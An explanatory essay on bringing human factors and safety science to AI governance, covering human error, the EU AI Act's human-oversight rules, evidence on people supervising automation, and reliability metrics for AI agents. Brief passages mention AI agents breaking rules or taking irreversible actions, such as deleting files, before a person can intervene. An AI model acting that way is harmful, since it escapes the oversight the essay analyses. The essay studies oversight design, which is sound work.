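# Applying human factors and safety science to the governance of AI systems

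## What human factors and safety science study, and why they are brought to AI

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people perform and err at work, and the design of tasks, tools and organisations to suit them. Safety science is the study of how accidents arise in technical and organisational systems and how to prevent them. The two disciplines overlap considerably, and both developed in work where momentary confusion can be fatal, first in military flying, then in civil aviation, nuclear power, the railways and medicine. Their modern history starts around the Second World War. According to Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), psychologists at Cambridge began to study the design of aircraft and armoured-vehicle equipment in 1939, and the US National Research Council set up a committee on aviation psychology the same year.

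Researchers bring this knowledge to AI partly because people still train AI systems, supervise them and decide when to release them, and those people get tired, misread screens and work under deadlines. AI systems also now do work that people used to do, so methods for catching a worker's errors might catch an AI system's errors too. This second reason is weaker than it seems, for reasons that are easier to explain after the basic ideas.

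### A "pilot error" that was a design fault

During the Second World War, the phrase "pilot error" appeared more and more often in American accident reports. Crews of the P-47 fighter and the B-17 and B-25 bombers would land safely and then, while still on the runway, raise the wheels instead of the flaps, the hinged wing panels that help an aircraft fly slowly. The Army Air Forces were puzzled, and in 1943 they asked Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at their Wright Field research base in Ohio, to find out why this kept happening.

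Chapanis found that the wheel and flap controls sat side by side in the cockpit, and in most cases were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. But on the C-47 transport, the two controls sat apart and worked in quite different ways, and copilots never retracted the wheels by mistake after landing. As a quick fix, the Army put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, so that crews could tell them apart by touch. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing, and the shaped controls became standard worldwide after the war.

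Roscoe wrote largely from recollection and letters, and he gives no accident counts from before and after the change. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, describes only the B-17 and places the mix-up in the busy minutes of the landing itself. The details are therefore somewhat uncertain. The diagnosis is still persuasive because crews in the same air force made the error in aircraft where the two controls were alike but not in the C-47, where they differed.

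In 1947 two other psychologists, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, examined 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, gathered through interviews and written reports (The Mobility Forum, *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, 2022). They found that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their experience or skill. If even the best pilots sometimes reach for the wrong lever, an air force cannot get rid of the error by selecting better pilots or retraining the ones it has.

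### Kinds of human error

A better-designed lever helps someone who reaches for the wrong one, but not someone who has misunderstood the situation or decided to skip the checklist. The British psychologist James Reason classified these cases in his book *Human Error* (1990), and safety specialists still use his terms.

- A **slip** is a right plan carried out wrongly. The nurse means to pick up one vial and picks up its neighbour.
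- A **lapse** is a failure of memory or attention in which a step drops out. Someone interrupts the nurse, and she forgets to give the dose.
- A **mistake** is a wrong plan carried out as intended. The nurse may apply a good rule to a patient it does not fit, or apply a bad rule. In an unfamiliar case, where she has no rule, she may reason from an incomplete picture.
- A **violation** is a deliberate departure from a rule. It may be routine, as when a whole ward skips a double check that takes too long, or exceptional. Reason also put sabotage here.

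The B-17 crews made slips, so changing the hardware was the right fix. The remedy for a mistake is better information or training. An investigator looking at a routine violation would first ask why the rule is so hard to follow.

Read and colleagues think the vocabulary of "human error" has done harm as well as good. Specialists commonly attribute 50% to 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry, and the US road safety agency attributes 94% of road crashes to the driver. People cite such figures as a reason to replace workers with automation. Yet "human error" in these counts often means only that an investigation stopped when it reached a person. Before Chapanis looked at the switches, all of those wheels-up accidents would have counted as human error. Read and colleagues prefer to start from local rationality, the idea that people mostly do what makes sense to them given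 their knowledge, goals and constraints. On this view, an "error" needs an explanation, which usually lies outside the person's head.

### Latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model

Reason used the term "latent condition" for a weakness in design, staffing or rules that goes unnoticed until it combines with an error. The twin switches are an example. They were in the aircraft when it left the factory and did no harm on most landings, and the person who placed them had no part in flying it. Designers, managers and rule-writers create most latent conditions, often years before anyone gets hurt. Reason compared retraining individuals to swatting mosquitoes, and removing latent conditions to draining the swamp where they breed.

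His best-known picture of how accidents happen is the Swiss cheese model. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable, and a careful organisation puts several safeguards between the hazard and the harm, such as an alarm, a checklist, a second person or a physical barrier. Each safeguard is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and shift. Some holes are latent conditions and others are errors made on the day. Usually a later slice stops what an earlier one let through, but an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up for a moment.

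The comfort in this picture depends on the safeguards failing independently, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose an organisation has three safeguards and each of them fails once in a hundred times. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that once in a thousand times some shared condition knocks out all three. Perhaps the same exhausted crew does the work, the check and the second check, or one budget cut has thinned the maintenance of every barrier. The chance of a complete failure is then about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times worse. Each safeguard, tested alone, still shows the same record of one failure in a hundred. In general the chance of a joint failure is the chance that the first safeguard fails, times the chance that the second fails *given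 that the first has failed*, and so on down the line, and it is those conditional chances that nobody can read off from separate tests. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason a common-cause failure. Adding more slices gives little protection against it if the new slices share the old weakness.

### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

System safety is the branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and managers, rather than of its individual parts. In the wheels-up landings, each part did what it was supposed to do: the switch closed its circuit, the motor raised the wheels, and the pilot made a quick, practised movement. A more reliable switch would not have prevented these accidents, and a more reliable motor would have made them more likely.

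The same thing can happen with no person at the controls. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, and investigators judged the most likely cause to be that the software treated a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that the signal was normal, expected noise from the legs and that the software did what its specification required. On her account, no component failed, and the loss resulted from how the legs and the software interacted. She has built a method of hazard analysis on this idea. It is also where system safety differs from the Swiss cheese model, in which something has to fail in every layer.

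Read and colleagues extend the argument to organisations. They draw on the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who proposed in 1997 that managers' pressure for efficiency and workers' preference for less effort slowly push behaviour towards the edge of what is safe. Everyone may be doing their job normally when the system crosses that edge, in which case an investigator looking for an error will not find one. One drawback of the approach is that somebody must decide where the system ends (at the cockpit, at the airline, or with the regulator as well), and Read and colleagues accept that this judgement depends on the purpose of the analysis.

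A good test score for an AI model describes only one part of a larger system. At a workshop session in June 2024, Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, said that Cruise had brought its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them enough on articulated buses, the long ones that bend in the middle. She argued that a system built for one setting should not count as safe in another (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025).

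### Direct use and use by analogy

There are two ways to apply all this to AI, and they need different evidence.

Direct use applies knowledge about people to those who build, supervise or regulate AI. David Bates of Harvard University, who spoke about medicine at the same workshop, feared that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves. Human factors researchers have studied a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Their findings could apply to a doctor who glances at an AI system's advice and clicks "approve", if the new setting is similar enough to the ones they studied. An experiment can settle whether a doctor using a chatbot behaves like a pilot using an autopilot.

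Use by analogy applies methods made for human workers to an AI system that does the work. Suppose a company wants to know how its AI agent might go wrong when it handles refunds. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An analyst could borrow the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which specialists have applied to flying and to petrochemical plants. She would break the job into small operations and, for each one, go through a list of error types such as a wrong action, a missed check or a garbled message. Then she would rate how likely and how serious each credible error is, and propose remedies.

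The procedure described so far does not require the worker to be a person, but SHERPA also lists psychological mechanisms behind the errors and conditions that make them more likely, such as noise, poor lighting and fatigue. These entries describe human beings. An AI agent does not get tired, and it may have weaknesses that the lists omit. The analyst must therefore assume either that the AI system errs for reasons like a person's or that the method works whatever the reasons are. Direct use requires neither assumption. The second is sometimes plausible for describing and counting errors, but it is much less plausible for remedies, since a remedy usually works through the cause, as the little rubber wheel on the lever worked because pilots could feel it with their hands.

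Many real arrangements combine people and AI. If an AI agent writes software and an engineer approves it, research on reviewer fatigue applies directly to the engineer but at best by analogy to the agent.

### Who has called for the transfer

Human factors specialists were calling for their field to be applied to AI before the current excitement about chatbots. In November 2019, Paul Salmon, Tony Carden and Peter Hancock, who work on human factors in Australia and the United States, presented *Humanising non-human systems* at a conference in Canberra. The paper was about artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. Their longer article, *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021), examined what fifteen categories of human factors method could offer the designers of "Prometheus", a fictional system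 of this kind created by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that every category could contribute something, though certain methods would need extending. The article identifies possible uses, but matching methods to an imaginary system cannot show how well they work on a real one.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Mission critical* (2023) just before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The briefing based its argument on how other sectors are regulated and hardly mentioned human error. Medicines, aviation, food and nuclear power all have regulators with legal powers, and none of these sectors treats voluntary standards as enough. The Civil Aviation Authority spent about £140 million a year and had some 1,270 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation spent about £90 million and had 671, while the government had made a one-off commitment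 of £100 million over 18 months to its Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute wrote that AI has no perfect analogue and that it was not judging how well the measures it cited from other sectors work. Its argument is strongest against the claim that regulation must wait because AI is new, and it leaves open which of those measures would help with AI.

At the National Academies workshop, Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation that helps run American national laboratories, suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks to AI. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that steep hierarchies and the fear of looking incompetent or negative keep employees from voicing safety concerns. These were the views of individual speakers. Peters and Bates both said that their fields were at the earliest stages of fitting AI into existing safety frameworks.

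Others have complained that the profession was slow to engage with AI. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in the journal *Ergonomics*, called the human factors community "strangely quiet" on AI while other disciplines argued loudly. The article attributes this partly to unwieldy methods, a lack of influence over company strategy, and timidity among researchers, who are trained to demand high standards of evidence and hesitate to make firm claims about a technology that changes faster than they can study it. Meanwhile, computer scientists working on explainable AI were reinventing ideas that human factors researchers had developed decades earlier, such as mental models and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Salmon and colleagues, 2023) likewise reported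 little evidence that the discipline was influencing programmes that aim to build artificial general intelligence.

This has changed somewhat in discussions, but evidence of influence is harder to find. The National Academies held a series of workshops on the subject, and Cummings, whom the *Ergonomics* article describes as a human factors professor, was on a panel. The article had proposed that the profession turn phrases such as "human agency and oversight", from the European Union's ethics guidelines, into concrete choices about how much to automate and what a supervisor must be able to see and do. In June 2024 the panel was still discussing what "human in the loop" ought to mean, and Cummings gave the example of people who could watch over autonomous vehicles but could not step in to prevent a crash.

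## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and the evidence on people who supervise machines

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending and policing, and AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. This is the clearest case in AI regulation where human factors research applies directly, because psychologists have spent decades studying people who supervise machines, and much of what they found is discouraging.

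### What the law requires, and from when

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
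- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

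Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system. This is a weaker requirement than showing that overseers do not over-rely on it. A provider could perhaps argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough, and it is hard to imagine what an inspector would look for as evidence of awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias, and identifies difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness.

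The human oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in mid-2027 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14.

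The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), three standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were out in draft that May, and most of the others were still in preparation. Much of what "effectively overseen" will mean in practice is therefore undecided.

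Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person approve its outputs, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summary.

### Why supervising automation is hard

The classic explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". An operator who used to run a chemical process by hand may now watch a computer run it. On most days nothing goes wrong, and few people can keep their attention on a screen where almost nothing happens. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people's minds drift from monotonous tasks without any decision to stop paying attention.

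Her skill also fades, because she no longer makes the small adjustments that kept her in practice. When a fault occurs that the computer cannot handle, she has to take over. The fault is likely to be one of the hardest she faces that year, because the computer handles the easier ones. She must work out what is happening, remember what to do and do it in time.

Improving the automation makes all three problems worse. If the computer fails once a year instead of once a week, the operator has less reason to watch and fewer chances to practise.

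Better automation can reduce accidents overall even if it makes supervisors less attentive. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year and its supervisor catches 90 of them, so 10 get through. If a better version makes only 10 errors and the supervisor, now inattentive, catches 2, then 8 get through. But the supervisor now contributes very little, and anyone who assumed that she would still catch 90% of errors would have expected only one to get through. A regulator who relies on oversight needs real figures for the new system, and measuring how well people caught the old system's errors will not provide them.

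### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

Some of the best measurements of how well people supervise machines come from cars that steer and brake by themselves while the driver supervises. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a study at Volvo Cars, 106 drivers took part in three experiments on a test track. In the main test, 76 of them supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed.

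Reminders had kept these drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and they had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. The drivers who crashed were looking at the object when they hit it. The study attributes this to a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation by Ljung Aust (2020), compared the trust ratings of the drivers who crashed with those of the other 55. Only drivers with high trust in the system crashed. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

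People may trust the equipment more on a test track than they would on a public road. But half an hour gives them little time to become complacent, and owners of such cars have months to do so.

A driving simulator study with 32 people, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, found even worse results. When the automation reached its limit in a bend, none of the drivers stayed in the lane. They had to put their hands back on the wheel before they could steer, and their steering reaction times rose to between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override it by pressing the accelerator. Half of the participants had received the kind of information found in car manuals, but at least nine of these 16 failed to override the braking, since only seven drivers succeeded overall.

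These results are directly relevant to Article 14. The drivers in both studies could override the machine, and many knew its limits, so they formally met several of the conditions in the Commission's list. But they lacked time and a clear signal that it was their turn to act. Louw et al. (2016) concluded from their own experiments that an automated car should direct the driver's attention to a hazard at least six seconds before a collision. Volvo's test drivers also did better when a more advanced system asked them to take over before they reached the same obstacle.

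Most stand-alone systems under Article 14 are not cars. A recruiter who reviews an AI system's ranking of job applicants has minutes rather than seconds to act, and her inattention does not endanger lives, so the findings on reaction time do not apply to her. The findings on trust and expectation plausibly do, because they do not depend on speed. She too may look straight at an error and not recognise it as something she has to correct.

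### Therac-25 and the warnings that meant nothing

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, retold the case in Military Times as a warning about AI with a "human in the loop". The machine combined the functions of two earlier models and automated more of the work. An operator had to confirm its actions, which was supposed to guarantee safety.

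The machine stopped often and displayed error messages that explained very little. The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", to continue the treatment. The stops were so common, and so rarely indicated a real problem, that operators restarted the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. A real malfunction looked like any other stop, and in one case an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly delivered a further overdose. Hospitals at first dismissed the possibility of a machine error, and the manufacturer insisted that overdoses could not happen. Only a sustained investigation uncovered several dangerous flaws in the software.

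Rough arithmetic shows why the operators pressed P. Suppose a machine stops forty times a day on 250 working days, or 10,000 times a year, and one of these stops is dangerous. An operator who always presses P makes the right choice 9,999 times. An operator who investigates every stop delays treatment unnecessarily 9,999 times, and may still fail to recognise the dangerous stop because the messages explain so little. Pressing P is therefore locally rational in the sense of the previous section. More training in vigilance would not have changed the odds, but fewer stops would have, as would a message that distinguished an overdose from a minor fault.

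The same thing can happen wherever a person has to approve a machine's routine actions. If an AI agent needs permission for every file it opens, its user will soon click "allow" without reading the requests. Requiring more approvals may then reduce oversight, even though the records will appear to show more of it.

### Do people rely on generative AI in the same way?

Most of this evidence predates generative AI. Research on older decision aids found both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a tool after seeing it make even a minor mistake and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. An overseer can therefore fail by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

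In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people adjust to errors by a generative tool. They showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. They paid from a fixed sum that the researchers had given everyone.

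The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who took the success rates at face value and did not mind risk would value the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents. That value falls by 20 cents from the best version of the tool to the worst, but the bids fell by only 6. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the new prompts themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

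Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at simple things looks unpredictable. The bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. So people may not treat a failure on an easy task as a stronger warning. However, the experiment measured people's willingness to use a tool, while Article 14 depends on their ability to catch its errors.

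A Financial Times column, republished in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, describes work by two academics at Wharton business school, who coined the term "cognitive surrender" for people adopting an AI's judgement in place of their own. The column also cites an eight-month study of generative AI at an American technology company, where a surge in productivity came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making. If that pattern is common, the people checking AI output will be both busier and more tired. Anthis and colleagues add that human-AI teams have generally failed to reach "strong synergy", meaning that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, partly because they fail to respond properly to errors. A law that requires a person to oversee an AI system therefore does not guarantee a better decision than the stronger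 of the two would have made alone.

### The case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that legal requirements for human oversight can do harm by making flawed systems seem legitimate. He reasons that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these rules require, but the presence of a reviewer reassures everyone, so an agency adopts a system it would otherwise have had to reject or repair. When the system causes harm, its vendor and the agency can blame the reviewer. Green would require the institution to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

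Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the reviewer's position in this story. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when an automated system fails, as The Straits Times quotes her 2019 paper, and so protects the system, or the company behind it, from blame.

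An experiment by Beckers and colleagues supports this. Each of 250 people read one of five short stories about a partially automated car that suddenly asks its driver to take over. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. In one story the driver was paying full attention, and in the others the driver was distracted, either by choice (reading the news, for instance) or because their mind had wandered. Participants assigned responsibility on 100-point scales, giving the manufacturer about 56 points less than the driver and the car about 65 points less.

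Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, and rated the driver's awareness about 31 points lower. But they did not blame the driver less, and they assigned about the same blame whether the driver's mind had wandered or the driver had chosen to read. They also did not shift any responsibility to the manufacturer. Participants were reacting to invented stories, and a court that hears expert evidence may judge differently. Beckers and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people did shift blame to the vehicle or its maker when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or override switch. This is a problem for Article 14 because a stop button gives the overseer some control but also gives others a reason to blame her, and the blame does not seem to depend on whether she could have pressed it in time.

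### When a human supervisor does help

Green's argument depends on how general the failure is. Oversight rules are mostly for show if people cannot supervise machines under any conditions, but if identifiable conditions cause the failure, a law can require better ones. The evidence modestly favours the second view. Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and The Straits Times column particularly credits training in how the different automatic modes work and fail, and occasional flying by hand to keep up skills.

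The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association with over 3,000 members, has turned this kind of experience into eleven recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. It sent the same recommendations to the US government in *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*. The most useful is the seventh, which covers safety-critical applications. Developers would have to test a system in realistic conditions with representative users, and show that those users can notice when the AI performs badly and take over safely in the time available. The test would have to allow for low vigilance and competing tasks. Green wants institutions to provide similar evidence, and the car in the Volvo experiment would have failed the test. Article 14 contains no such test, although the missing standards could still introduce one.

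Time is the easiest condition to check. A driver needs a warning several seconds before the hazard, and an office reviewer needs a caseload small enough to read each file. Neither Article 14 nor the deployer's duty in Article 26 mentions time explicitly, although "necessary support" could be read to include it. When a person does not have enough time to step in, HFES wants the system to fall back to a safe state on its own. A hiring tool can do this simply by stopping and leaving the applications in a queue, but it is harder for an AI agent that has already sent an email or deleted files.

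Overseers must get information when they need it. HFES asks for live indications of the AI's confidence and its reliability in the current situation, and for noticeable alerts when a person has to intervene. The Therac-25 shows that alerts are useful only if they are rare and specific. HFES also wants systems to explain their recommendations, but this remedy is more doubtful. HFES itself warns that people anchor on an AI's recommendation and then look for reasons to agree or disagree, and an AI agent's explanation of its own work may persuade a reviewer rather than inform her.

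HFES pays less attention to authority and mainly asks for override controls. But a reviewer can have an override button and still be unable to use it, for example because her manager counts every rejected recommendation as a delay. Article 26 is better on this point because it explicitly requires that the people overseeing the system have authority. HFES addresses the moral crumple zone more directly than the AI Act's oversight article does. It considers holding users accountable for systems whose limits they often cannot know inappropriate, and would make developers liable for how their systems perform.

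Of these conditions, organisations are most likely to neglect practice, because it takes working time and produces nothing visible. HFES recommends new training with every software update, but this will be hard to do for AI services that change every few weeks. Training also differs somewhat from practice. Pilots' habit of flying by hand suggests that a radiologist who works with AI should regularly read some scans without it, and that a loan officer should decide some applications before seeing the system's score.

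HFES represents the profession that would carry out much of this testing, so it has an interest in promoting user tests. But the tests can be simple. A bank could add a few applications with known errors to a loan officer's normal queue, at the normal pace and towards the end of the day, and count how many she catches. If she catches very few, the bank should not count her approval as a safeguard, even if her job description includes oversight. It could then give her fewer cases, send her only the doubtful ones, or stop using the system for that decision.

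## From tables of human error to measured error rates of AI agents

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely a control-room crew is to make a mistake in an accident. They can rarely measure this directly, because most crews will never see such an accident. A bank, by contrast, can count how many planted errors a loan officer catches, because loan files arrive every day. Researchers now measure similar error rates for AI agents, which anyone with enough computing power can run on the same task repeatedly.

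### How engineers put a number on human error

The analysis starts with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of a nuclear plant that traces which combinations of failures could damage the reactor. Some parts of the model depend on a person's action, such as closing a valve or starting a pump. For each such action, the analyst must supply a human error probability, the expected share of attempts in which a person makes a defined error. She splits the action into tasks, takes a base probability for each, and multiplies it to account for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress or lack of time that make the error more or less likely.

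Early methods for estimating the probability of human error relied on long printed tables. The best known, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, dates from the 1960s. It treats each step of a task as either a success or a failure, and the analyst looks up the step's base probability of error. Its creator, Alan Swain, also distinguished errors of omission, where someone leaves out a required action, from errors of commission, where someone does the wrong thing or something unnecessary.

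Human error rates have always been less certain than the tables make them look. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list scarce data and a continuing reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent problems.

### A worked example

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis) is a simplified method whose manual the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6883. It has only two base error probabilities, 0.01 for a diagnosis (the crew working out what is happening) and 0.001 for an action (someone carrying out a known step). Analysts then adjust these for eight shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes.

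Suppose a tube bursts in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. Radioactive water leaks into the steam side, and the crew must work out which generator is leaking so that they can isolate it. The analyst judges that they have barely enough time (a multiplier of 10), that stress is high (2) and that the displays are poor (10). She rates the other five factors as normal, so each has a multiplier of 1. The result is

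0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2,

which cannot be a probability. For cases with three or more unfavourable factors, the manual therefore gives a correction. If *b* is the base probability and *M* is the product of the multipliers, then

error probability = *bM* / (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1).

With *b* = 0.01 and *M* = 200, the formula gives 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. It multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the result can approach 1 but never exceed it.

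Isolating the generator is a separate action. If high stress is the only problem by then, the probability of error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which adds little to the total because almost all the risk is in the diagnosis. If the plant replaced the poor displays with ordinary ones, two unfavourable factors would remain, the correction would no longer apply, and the probability of a diagnosis error would fall to 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. This comparison is useful to an engineer with money for only one improvement, even if she does not fully trust either probability.

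She has good reason for doubt, because a colleague who rated the time in the same accident as normal instead of barely adequate would get 0.2, even with the poor displays. That one change in judgement would lower the estimate as much as installing better displays. Under the NRC's step-by-step guide to SPAR-H, the analyst also adjusts for dependence between errors and applies a minimum error probability, so that no crew is rated as nearly infallible.

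### How well the predictions matched real crews

Researchers tested such methods by comparing their predictions with what crews actually did. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises the largest comparison, which involved organisations from ten countries. Real crews handled simulated accidents in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator at Halden in Norway, and analysts used different methods to predict where the crews would have trouble. According to the NRC's volume on the third phase, the predictions covered nine actions after a steam generator tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators.

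The results were mixed at best. A later conference paper, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, reports that the methods underestimated errors in one accident scenario and overestimated them in another. It gives the spread between calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", which apparently means a factor approaching a thousand. The results depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave unclear guidance and analysts filled the gaps in their own ways.

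The simulator results were also an imprecise benchmark. If ten crews attempt an action and all succeed, the true error probability could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The study accounted for this by putting statistical bounds around the observed error rates. An experiment this small can still show which actions are hard and why, and whether a method ranks them in the wrong order, but it cannot distinguish an error probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01. The study also covered only control-room work during accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* documents both this study and a second one that made the same kind of comparison in the United States.

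Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) see a deeper problem than poor guidance. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, they object that the standard methods model one operator at a time and treat stress or workload as a fixed multiplier, although both change during an accident. They note that the crew at Three Mile Island in 1979 misunderstood the reactor's condition for nearly 138 minutes, despite growing evidence to the contrary. Multiplying one operator's error probability by a stress factor does not capture how crew members can persuade one another of a mistaken view.

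They propose having language models play the crew instead. In their simulation of Three Mile Island, the wrong diagnosis lasted 134.8 minutes, close to the historical duration, but the match partly results from the setup. The whole simulation covered only about 150 minutes, and a "moderator" program gave the simulated operators hidden guidance whenever they behaved in historically implausible ways, for example by recovering too early. Even so, the simulation passed only 43.5% of the plausibility checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6% of those for Chernobyl, so it cannot replace watching real crews.

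### Measuring AI agents directly

Analysts have much less need to guess with AI agents, because they can give an agent the same task many times without it getting tired or remembering the last attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models this way in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They argue that the usual benchmark score, the share of tasks an agent completes, leaves out most of what a safety engineer would want to know. After surveying practice in aviation, nuclear power, railways and other industries, they chose four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics.

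| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Faults in its tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines the two |
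| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Each agent attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA consists of 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In the airline tasks, the agent deals with a simulated customer who wants something such as a refund or a different flight. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They ran every agent on every task five times under normal conditions, and also tested it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool faults.

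The changed conditions look a little like performance shaping factors, except that the researchers measured their effects. But the robustness score, which is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, can make an effect look smaller than it would in a nuclear analysis. If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 95% to 90%, the score is still about 0.95, even though the error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. In SPAR-H, that doubling would be a multiplier of 2, the same as for high stress.

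### The consistency formula

An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks may always succeed on the same ones and always fail on the rest. Its owner can find the hard tasks and send them to a person. Another agent with the same score may have a 60% chance on every task, so that no task is safe to give it. The outcome-consistency metric tells the two apart. For each task, the researchers take the share of successful runs, *p*, and calculate

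consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

They then average over all the tasks. Four successes in five runs of a task make *p* = 0.8, so the consistency for that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes in five give 0.04. Five out of five gives 1, and so does zero out of five, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The metric therefore has to be read alongside accuracy.

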